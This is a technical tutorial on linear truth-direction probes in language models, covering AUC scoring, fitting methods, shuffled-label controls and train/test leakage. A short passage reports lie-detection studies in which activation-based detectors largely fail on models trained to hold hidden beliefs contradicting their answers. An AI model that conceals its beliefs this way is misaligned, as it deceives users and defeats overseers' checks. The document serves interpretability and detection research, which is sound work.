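# Testing truth directions in language models: shuffled-label controls and generalisation to new facts

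## What a truth direction is and how it is scored

A truth direction is a line in a language model's activation space along which true and false statements separate. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its activations are the lists of numbers it computes to make each prediction. To look for a truth direction, researchers usually collect statements they can label true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", run them through the model and record the activations. They then fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts the labels from the activations, and leave the model unchanged. If the probe also correctly classifies statements it was not fitted on, the activations contain information that at least correlates with truth.

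In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use "truth" to mean only the factual correctness of simple declarative statements. They exclude correct answers to questions, insincere opinions, and falsehoods that a model produces because a user asked for them. The labels reflect the facts, not what the model has learned, so a probe may fail on a statement because the model never learned the fact.

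Language models output falsehoods, sometimes apparently when the correct information is available inside them. With a reliable reading of truth from the activations, auditors could check the output against it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that the truth of a sentence affects what is likely to come after it. A text that says the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception, while a text that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets. A network that predicts text well should therefore compute something about truth. But this information may not lie along a single direction, and it may reflect something other than truth, such as how commonly people believe the sentence.

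### From a sentence to a score

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the", which could become five tokens, one per word. The model converts each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using its previous value and the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for "plays" can therefore take in information from "Mike" and "Trout", but not from "for".

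From here on, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main example in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and the researcher has to choose among them. Most work uses the last token, often the full stop, because it is the only one whose activations can include information from the whole sentence. The layer is harder to choose. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple city facts score almost perfectly from layer 4 on, while probes for arithmetic statements do well only much deeper in the network.

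A linear probe turns the chosen activation x into a single score:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as x, and w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds the products. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount. For example, if the activations were only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 3), with w = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and b = −0.1, the score would be 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that true statements tend to score high and false ones low.

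The vector w is the truth direction. An activation's score depends only on its position along w, so the probe reduces 4,096 dimensions to one. Poulis and colleagues define the direction this way. They also subtract the average training activation from every x, which lets them drop b, and pass the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), to get a probability between 0 and 1. Neither step changes the order in which the probe ranks statements.

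### AUC, worked by hand

The order is what the usual measure depends on. AUC, short for "area under the curve" (many papers write AUROC), is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, with a tie counting as half. Take six statements with invented scores:

| Statement | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 2.1 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | 0.9 |
| Oslo is in Norway | true | −0.2 |
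| Cairo is in Chile | false | 0.4 |
| Tokyo is in Poland | false | −0.8 |
| Rome is in Canada | false | −1.5 |

Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. The Paris and Lima statements each score above all three false ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The Oslo statement scores above the Tokyo and Rome statements but below the Cairo one, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

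Accuracy, the share of statements labelled correctly, also needs a threshold. If every score above 0 counts as "true", the probe mislabels Oslo and Cairo, and its accuracy is 4/6. Adding 3 to every score makes all six positive, so the probe labels every statement true and accuracy drops to 3/6. The AUC is still 8/9 because the order of the scores does not change.

Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 statements that a language model had generated, about half of them true. With activations from the 28th layer, the AUC was 0.76, but accuracy at the standard threshold was only 64% because the classifier called far too many statements true. They then used 30% of the statements to choose a better threshold, and accuracy on the remaining 70% was 71%. The AUC had already shown that the ranking was better than the accuracy suggested. But flagging individual statements also requires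 a threshold, which must be chosen on data outside the test set.

An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores rank true statements above false ones no more often than chance. An AUC near 0 means that the scores separate the two groups well but rank false statements above true ones. Reversing the sign of w in the example flips the order of every pair, so only one of the nine is in the right order and the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.11, although the probe separates the statements just as well as before.

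*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example of an AUC near zero. In that study, the true answer and the answer prescribed for the model are the same on "ally" trials and opposite on "rival" trials. At the model's final layer, a probe fitted to truth on ally trials alone had an average AUC of 0.006 on new rival trials. Reversing the labels changes an AUC to one minus its original value, so the same scores had an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of trial, ranked the truth perfectly on the same rival trials, which shows that the information was still present. The first probe missed it because truth and prescription cannot be distinguished using ally trials alone.

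### Three claims that need different tests

Discussions of truth directions often conflate three claims: that truth can be read from the activations, that the same direction works on new facts, and that the model uses the direction when it produces output.

Readability is the weakest of them. Testing it requires a score on statements outside the training data and a comparison with what the same procedure yields when there is nothing to find. A common comparison is the shuffled-label control, in which the researcher randomly reassigns the labels and refits the probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for the correctness of medical answers had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77 with the real labels and 0.49 on average with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe reads correctness and not spurious structure.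 The control supports only part of that conclusion, because shuffling breaks the labels' link both to correctness and to anything that merely accompanies correctness in the data, so it cannot show which of these the probe reads.

To test the claim about new facts, the researcher has to keep the direction fixed and change the statements, using other facts, other topics, other wording and negations. Poulis and colleagues show that a probe can do well on sentences like those it was trained on and still fail this test. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new sentences of that form, but their AUC on negated sentences was close to 0. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled both. The early directions evidently tracked something like whether the city and the country belong together, which makes an affirmative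 sentence true and a negated one false.

A classification score cannot show whether the model uses the direction, which is a causal question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. To test for causal influence, a researcher can add a multiple of w to an activation, or remove the part of the activation that lies along w, and watch whether the output changes. A clear change is evidence of causal influence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere.

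Marks and Tegmark ran such an intervention on two models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family. They gave each model statements about the meaning of Spanish words, each followed by a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and left the last verdict for the model to fill in. Then they shifted the activations at the end of the last statement along a candidate direction. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction fitted on city statements by logistic regression, a standard way of training linear classifiers, had effects of 0.13 (false to true) and 0.19 (true to false). The direction from the average false activation to the average true one, fitted on the same statements, had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, although the two directions were about equally accurate as probes for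 classifying the Spanish statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their effects were almost equal.

In the same experiment, Marks and Tegmark also fitted a difference-of-means direction on non-factual text whose last word was either likely or unlikely. Its causal effects in the smaller model were 0.70 and 0.54, although probes trained on this text fell below chance on some true/false datasets. The large effects may arise because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Neither a large causal effect on one set of statements nor a high AUC is enough to make a direction a truth direction.

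### Early history

The first results date from 2022 and 2023, on models that are now several generations old. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction without using labels. They phrased each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then searched for a direction along which the two versions received confident probabilities adding up to 1. Across five models, this gave 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Consistency alone cannot determine which end of the direction is "true", so they reported the better of the two readings on each test set, which meant no score could fall below 50%. Azaria and Mitchell used labels to train a small non-linear network on five topics and tested it on a sixth, with average accuracies of 71% and 83%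 for their two language models. Because the network was not linear, their result is more about whether truth can be read from a model's internal activations than about whether it lies along a direction.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced intervention to this line of research in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They shifted activations at a limited number of attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) while the model generated text. This raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark combined classification, transfer and intervention on simple datasets built for the purpose, and argued that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

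By then, Levinstein and Herrmann had rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers and found that they failed on negated statements, and Marks and Tegmark open their own paper by calling the earlier results controversial. Researchers agreed that the probes scored well on data like their training data, but disagreed about what the scores were evidence of. A probe that has found truth and a probe that has found something correlated with truth can have the same AUC unless the test includes statements for which truth and the correlated property differ.

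Better probes have not settled the debate, and recent work has often moved to a harder, related problem, whether a model's own output is honest. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors improved with model capability across 31 models prompted to lie. The activation-based detectors did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs at odds with their answers. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character and the probes could not use differences between prompts to tell them apart.

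## Building the statements and fitting the direction

A probe picks up any property that separates the true training statements from the false ones, so much of the preparation goes into removing such properties, other than truth, before fitting. Later work, including that of Poulis and colleagues, often starts from the datasets that Marks and Tegmark wrote for this purpose.

### The statements

Each of their curated datasets keeps to one topic and one sentence template:

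| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | true |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | true |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| Smaller than | Fifty-two is smaller than eighty-one. | true |
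| Conjunctions | It is the case both that [city statement] and that [city statement]. | true if both parts are |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that [city statement] or that [city statement]. | true if at least one part is |

Marks and Tegmark also adapted three uncurated sets from other researchers: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 assorted claims that a language model wrote and people labelled, and 31,960 statements from CounterFact, a collection for experiments on how models store facts. These sets are more varied but messier. For example, one statement labelled "true" is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." They use these sets only for testing.

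A balanced dataset needs equal numbers of true and false statements, and its wording should not predict which are true. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a false one, drawn at random with weights matching how often each country appears in the true statements. If every country were equally likely to be drawn, China, which has many large cities, would appear mostly in true statements, and a probe could beat chance using the last word alone. For conjunctions, Marks and Tegmark make each half true independently with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that both are true half the time. With a probability of 1/2, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. A classifier given only the text can measure how well the wording still predicts whether a statement is true.

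The labels also have to be indisputable, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the probe or the label is wrong. One of the two authors, a Spanish speaker, checked the translations by hand and removed words with several acceptable meanings. They also removed city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list.

Finally, a probe can only find information that the model has. Before fitting anything, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gave each model the beginning of 200 CounterFact statements and counted how often the correct ending appeared within eight tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, it appeared 64 times. This is a lower bound on what the model knows, because it may know a fact but continue the sentence in some other way. On 45 pairs of common facts that the model does reproduce, a logistic-regression probe had an AUC of 0.989 on held-out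 pairs, compared with 0.854 on 250 CounterFact pairs. The two sets differ in other ways too, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

A researcher can also drop items that the model cannot answer correctly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when asked. They note that their cut-off still admits emails on which the model is nearly undecided. After this filtering, the result covers only what the model can already answer.

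Using well-known facts creates a problem because true statements about them also tend to be more probable as text. Marks and Tegmark measured this using the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the translations. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that detects only text probability would therefore do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones.

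To test for such a probe directly, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", the non-factual text from their intervention experiment. It contains 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A direction fitted on this text separates probable from improbable endings without any labels about facts. If it classified true and false statements as well as the truth probes do, the truth probes might be detecting only probability. It fails on some true/false datasets, which counts against that explanation.

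### Which token and which layer

To choose where to read the model's activations, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements with their verdicts, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with no verdict. A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They stored every activation from the Toronto run, then ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in the Toronto activation at a single token and layer, and recorded how far the output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

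Swapping activations had a large effect in three places. At the city name, the activations probably encode which city it is. At the end of the prompt, they already encode the verdict, and the model's output step turns them directly into words like "true". The third place was the end of the statement itself, over its last word and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations there store whether the statement is true. They fit their probes at the full stop, in the last layer where swapping still mattered, which was layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B.

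The patching result only partly supports this use. It shows that something at the full stop influences the verdict, but that could be whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the statement is true. The patching experiment also prompted the model for verdicts, while the probes were fitted on statements without such a prompt. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop mattered for the city statements but not for the translations, so the test needs to be repeated for each model and type of statement.

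Another reason to prefer the full stop to the last word is that activations at the last word can reflect the word itself. When Marks and Tegmark read activations there, this sometimes accounted for the largest differences between them, and statements ending in "China" formed a cluster regardless of truth. Vicidomini measured the effect at layer 0, where an activation depends only on its own token. Without a full stop, a truth direction fitted at that layer had an average held-out AUC of 0.534 across six models. With a full stop, the AUC was exactly 0.500 because every statement ended in the same token. Scores from later layers then have to come from information that the model moved to the full stop.

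The layer is harder to choose in advance. Besides patching, researchers have picked the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false groups to variance within them. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers across nine tasks, so they fitted a probe at every layer. The middle of the network is a sensible place to start such a scan. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes are most accurate in the middle layers of all its models, and in Vicidomini's 14 models the best layer was between 36% and 63% of the way through. The choice should use data outside the test set, since picking the layer with the best test score inflates that score. Even then, a high score on affirmative statements is not enough, because early-layer probes can reverse on negated ones.

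The text around a statement also affects the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple city facts, the two versions gave almost perpendicular directions in the early and middle layers. The prompted version ended in a colon instead of a full stop, but replacing the colon did not change the finding in the layers where truth directions appear. A direction is therefore specific to a prompt format as well as to a model and a layer, so fitting it on one format and using it on another is a transfer test.

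### Fitting with labels

Suppose there are n training statements, with activations x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ, where y is 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression turns each score into a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, and picks the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The bracket penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The last term, scaled by λ, keeps the weights small. This penalty is needed because activations usually have more dimensions than there are statements. Poulis and colleagues, for example, trained on 1,116 city statements, each represented by 4,096 numbers. With that many dimensions, some w will almost always separate the training statements perfectly, whatever the labels. Without the penalty, the weights would then grow without limit, and their direction would approach the one that leaves the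 widest gap between the two groups.

The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. With μ₁ as the average true activation and μ₀ as the average false one,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Its covariance-corrected form is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ here stands for the covariance matrix of the activations around their own group's average. It records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Statisticians know this as linear discriminant analysis, or Fisher's rule. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data, and with two bell-shaped (Gaussian) groups that have the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction. They use the corrected form only to classify new statements from the training dataset. On other datasets the covariance may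 be different, so they use the plain difference of means.

Scaling can also change the direction. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) rescales every dimension to the same spread before logistic regression but uses raw activations for the difference of means. The logistic weights therefore apply to the rescaled dimensions. Anyone comparing the two directions, or adding the logistic one to an activation, must first divide each logistic weight by the original spread of its dimension.

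### A worked example in two dimensions

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when no other feature in the data is correlated with truth. A two-dimensional example can show how this happens.

Let truth add (2, 0) to the activation of a true statement and (−2, 0) to that of a false one. Let a second feature, the fame of the city, add (1, 2) for a famous city and (−1, −2) for an obscure one. Fame is independent of truth, but its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. There are four kinds of statement:

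| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous | (3, 2) | 3 | 4 |
| True, obscure | (1, −2) | 1 | 4 |
| False, famous | (−1, 2) | −1 | −4 |
| False, obscure | (−3, −2) | −3 | −4 |

With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the average true activation is (2, 0) and the average false one is (−2, 0). Their difference is (4, 0), which points exactly along the truth axis.

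Logistic regression without a penalty finds the direction with the widest gap between true and false statements. Along (1, 0), the closest statements are only 1 unit from the boundary. Along (2, −1), fame has no effect on the score, because 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, and every statement is 4/√5, or about 1.8 units, from the boundary. Logistic regression therefore finds (2, −1), which is 27 degrees away from the truth direction.

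The covariance correction tilts the direction the same way. Only fame varies within each group, so the covariance matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), has no inverse. Adding 1 to both diagonal entries makes it invertible, and the corrected direction becomes (10/3, −4/3), which is 22 degrees from truth. Adding 100 instead reduces the angle to about 1 degree. Similarly, with balanced labels and a very strong penalty, the logistic regression direction approaches the difference of means.

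The tilt helps with new statements of the same kind because it removes the effect of fame from the score. It hurts when something else changes the second coordinate. Suppose longer sentences raise that coordinate, and a long true statement has the activation (2, 5). The difference-of-means direction correctly gives it a positive score, 2, but the logistic direction, (2, −1), gives it −1. The tilt also affects interventions. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it changes the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. In the example, the difference-of-means step goes from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), the actual average of the true statements. The logistic step ends at (1.2, −1.6). This may be why the difference-of-means direction had larger causal effects in LLaMA-2-13B, but the example assumes the geometry that produces this result, and the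 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no such difference.

The difference of means shifts when true and false statements differ in something besides truth. Suppose three quarters of the true statements concern famous cities but only a quarter of the false ones do. The group averages move to (2.5, 1) and (−2.5, −1). Their difference, (5, 2), is now 22 degrees off, towards fame. Unpenalised logistic regression still returns (2, −1), because the four kinds of point have not moved. So balancing the statements on such features is especially important for the difference of means.

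### Fitting without truth labels

Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, uses the model's activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. The two activations differ because the last words differ and because only one answer is correct. To reduce the effect of the last word, the method subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation and the average "no" activation from each "no" activation.

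A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to about 1, and the second when at least one of them is near 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. Both terms are needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a first term of 0 but a second of 0.25, while one that always outputs 0 has a second term of 0 but a first of 1. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The formula contains no information about truth, so any other property present in exactly one text of each pair would satisfy it equally well.

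They also tried a simpler method, subtracting one activation in each pair from the other and taking the main axis along which these differences vary. It averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for the full method. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still uses this simpler method, after subtracting the averages in the same way.

Vicidomini applies the idea to plain statements. The material is minimal pairs, which are two affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Inserting "not" would have made a false counterpart too, but it changes the length of the sentence and mixes the effect of negation with that of truth. For each pair i, let dᵢ be the activation of the true sentence minus that of the false one. The axis is the unit vector v that maximises

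Σ (v·dᵢ)²

and a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds it without any training. Swapping the labels within a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, and squaring removes the minus sign. The axis is therefore the same whichever sentence in each pair carries the label "true".

This makes only the fitting label-free. Someone still has to know the facts to write the pairs and, as with contrast-consistent search, has to label which end of the axis corresponds to true statements.

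The way statements are paired strongly affects the fitted axis. In the two-dimensional example, pairing true and false statements about equally famous cities always gives the difference (4, 0), so the main axis of the differences points exactly along the truth direction. If each true statement about a famous city is instead paired with a false one about an obscure city, and each true statement about an obscure city with a false one about a famous city, the differences are (6, 4) and (2, −4). The main axis is then 38 degrees off, although the average difference is still (4, 0).

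On the 45 pairs of common facts, the axis had an AUC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.989 for logistic regression. Vicidomini then tested 14 models, none larger than about 3 billion parameters, on 250 CounterFact pairs each. "Facts known" is the share of the 200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

| Model | Facts known | AUC, label-free axis | AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
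| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31% | 0.748 | 0.831 |
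| Phi-2 | 38% | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Granite-1B-A400M | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 |
| Granite-3B-A800M | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 |

The axis averages 0.75 and logistic regression averages 0.83, with logistic regression ahead in every model. Logistic regression also scores statements along a single direction, so the gap shows only that the main axis of the differences is not the best direction. It does not support Vicidomini's interpretation that some truth-related information does not fit on a single direction. Vicidomini also reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as models know more of the facts. This is true of the two Llama models, but in the Gemma and Granite pairs the gap is larger for the model that knows more.

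The method has a more serious limit when the data include negations. With affirmative and negated pairs together, the main axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B no longer followed truth. Its cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.959 with a direction that ranks true above false in affirmative statements and false above true in negated ones, but only 0.157 with the direction that ranks true above false in both. This happens because the method sums squared differences, so their signs don't matter. A property that goes with truth in half of the pairs and with falsehood in the other half therefore counts in full, although it would cancel out in an average of the differences.

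### When examples are few

A shortage of data hurts the covariance-corrected probe most. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer statements than dimensions. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) proves that if the number of examples stays below some fixed fraction of the number of dimensions, Fisher's rule is not consistent, meaning that its error need not approach the lowest possible error as the data grow. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* cites an earlier proof that, with many variables, a rule that ignores the covariances and uses only each variable's variance does far better than Fisher's rule under broad conditions. That rule is the difference of means with each dimension divided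 by its variance.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated matrix with a mixture of itself and a simpler one, often a multiple of the identity matrix. Adding 1 to the diagonal in the worked example had the same purpose. *HalluTracer* (2026) measured the effect of shrinkage, although on combining probe scores from several layers rather than on raw activations. With one sixteenth of the training data, weights from the unshrunk covariance did worse than a plain average of the layers in every condition, by 0.2 to 9.2 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. With the most favourable amount of shrinkage, the difference was at most 0.58 points. Large datasets also reduce the problem. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* fits its unshrunk version on between 643,000 and 1.22 million examples.

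The main argument for the difference of means in small samples is that it estimates only two averages and has no settings to tune. Its accuracy relative to other methods depends on the test. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that logistic regression and a similar method, the linear support vector machine, were the most accurate on held-out statements, while the difference of means was reasonable but less accurate. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, logistic regression and the difference of means performed similarly in most writing styles. In the style labelled "note", the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 AUC on average. We would expect this from the worked example if the tilt of logistic regression fits the training data too closely, but the comparison does not establish the cause.

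Logistic regression can work with small samples if it has a penalty. On Vicidomini's common facts, it reached an AUC of 0.989 in five-fold cross-validation, with each probe trained on only 36 pairs. With contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues sometimes got good accuracy from a single pair, though the results varied widely between datasets. They also used the prompt on which each model already answered best, and choosing that prompt requires labels. For minimal pairs without labels, the difference axis is the natural choice, as long as the pairs are closely matched and do not mix affirmative and negated sentences.

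Tyagi and Heimersheim tested what happens when only positive examples are scarce. With 1 to 10 positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUC of their best probes by about 0.05 on both spam and dishonest answers, compared with using equal numbers. The gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. They kept the probe settings fixed in their main experiments because so few positives leave none to spare for tuning. This scarcity is less of a problem for simple factual statements, because anyone who can write a true one can usually write a false one.

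To make up for missing examples, they had a language model write extra spam emails from the few real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as collecting twice as many real ones, but performance generally fell at ten or twenty times the original number. A probe that compares each activation with the two group averages got markedly worse, possibly because many near-identical emails pulled one average towards their shared style. The difference of means uses the same averages, so a few dozen varied facts will probably work better than hundreds of rewrites of the same few.

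## Splitting the data so that the test facts are new

A probe can fit almost any labels on its training statements, so researchers set some of the data aside for testing. But datasets for truth probes often contain each fact several times, in a true and a false version or in several wordings. If a researcher splits the rows at random, most test statements will have another version of the same fact in the training set, and the score will partly depend on what the probe learned from that version.

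### What "new" can mean

Suppose the training set contains "The city of Oslo is in Norway", labelled true. A test statement can be new in five senses, from weakest to strongest:

| What is new | Example of a test statement | What the probe could reuse from training |
|---|---|---|
| The row | The city of Oslo is in Chad. | The label of a nearly identical sentence |
| The wording | Oslo is a Norwegian city. | The label of the same claim |
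| The fact | Oslo hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics. | The label that statements about Oslo usually have |
| The entity | The city of Lima is in Peru. | Habits of this sentence pattern |
| The template | Peru's capital is Lima. | Habits of the topic or the dataset |

A fact-level split keeps all versions of a fact together in either the training set or the test set, which prevents the first two kinds of reuse. Researchers need at least this split to claim that a direction works on new facts. If the dataset has several facts about each person or city, they should also keep all the facts about each one in the same set.

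City statements name both a city and a country, so grouping by city is not enough to make the countries in the test set new. "Oslo is in Peru" shares a country with "Lima is in Peru", and false statements like it create such overlaps throughout the dataset. One solution is to divide the countries between the training and test sets first, put each city in the same set as its own country, and choose the countries for false statements from that set too.

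### How a leak changes the score

A small example shows that a leak can raise or lower the score. Each activation in the example has four numbers. The first three correspond to Oslo, Lima and Cairo, and each is 3 if the statement is about that city and 0 otherwise. The fourth is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. In this example, rewording a statement does not change its activation.

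The training set has two statements, "Oslo is in Norway", at (3, 0, 0, 1), and "Lima is in Chad", at (0, 3, 0, −1). The difference-of-means direction is the first activation minus the second, (3, −3, 0, 2). A positive score counts as "true". Setting the fourth number to 0 everywhere removes all information about truth from the activations. The last column of the table gives the scores after this change and a refit of the direction.

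| Test statement | Label | Score | Score with no truth signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is a Norwegian city | true | 11 | 9 |
| Lima is a Chadian city | false | −11 | −9 |
| Oslo is in Chad | false | 7 | 9 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | −7 | −9 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | 2 | 0 |
| Cairo is in Peru | false | −2 | 0 |

The probe has learned that Oslo goes with "true" and Lima with "false". It therefore gets both reworded statements right even when the activations contain no truth signal, and both opposite versions wrong even when the signal is there. Only the Cairo statements, whose fact is new, show whether a probe has found the truth signal.

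If the training set had both the true and false versions of the Oslo and Lima facts, the cities would cancel out and the direction would be (0, 0, 0, 2). Reworded statements would still be an unreliable test in practice, because a real activation can also reflect the combination of Oslo and Norway, which always has the same label.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports a real case of the opposite-label leak. The probe was meant to detect when a passage contradicts the model's memory. Its training examples came in pairs, one with a passage that agrees with the model's memory and one in which a different name replaces the correct answer. When Yen split the rows at random, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56.

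The cause is the same as for "Oslo is in Chad". A test row was often a near-copy of a training row with the opposite label, and the probe gave it that row's label. Suppose 80% of the rows go into training, and the probe gives each test row the label of its near-copy if that near-copy was in the training set, and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Yen's probe was less extreme, presumably because it had also learned something useful.

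An accuracy of 0.244 is low enough to raise suspicion. At a layer with a stronger signal, the same leak could lower a good score to a mediocre one without anyone noticing, so Yen advises against choosing a layer by its accuracy on a leaky split. Doing so caused no visible harm here, because the leaky split picked layer 20, where accuracy averages 0.88 with a proper split.

### Seen facts in a new style

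*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, by Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (September 2026), measured a leak of the second kind, where the test texts reword facts from the training data. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and with one wrong answer. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote both versions in four styles, producing 4,000 texts: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical notes and colloquial internet writing.

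The experiment used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, logistic-regression probes were fitted on the textbook versions of 400 facts, and the other 100 facts were held out. The probes read the model's activations after a prompt asking whether the answer is medically correct. Both versions of a fact stay on the same side of the split, so each style has 200 test texts about facts that were not used to fit the probes.

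In an earlier version of the test, Mishra and colleagues used held-out facts only for the textbook score. They scored the other three styles on all 500 facts, including the 400 that the probe had already seen in textbook style. In that version, AUC fell by an average of 0.053 from textbook to the other styles. On the 100 held-out facts it fell by 0.095, so the overlap had made the drop look 0.042 smaller than it was.

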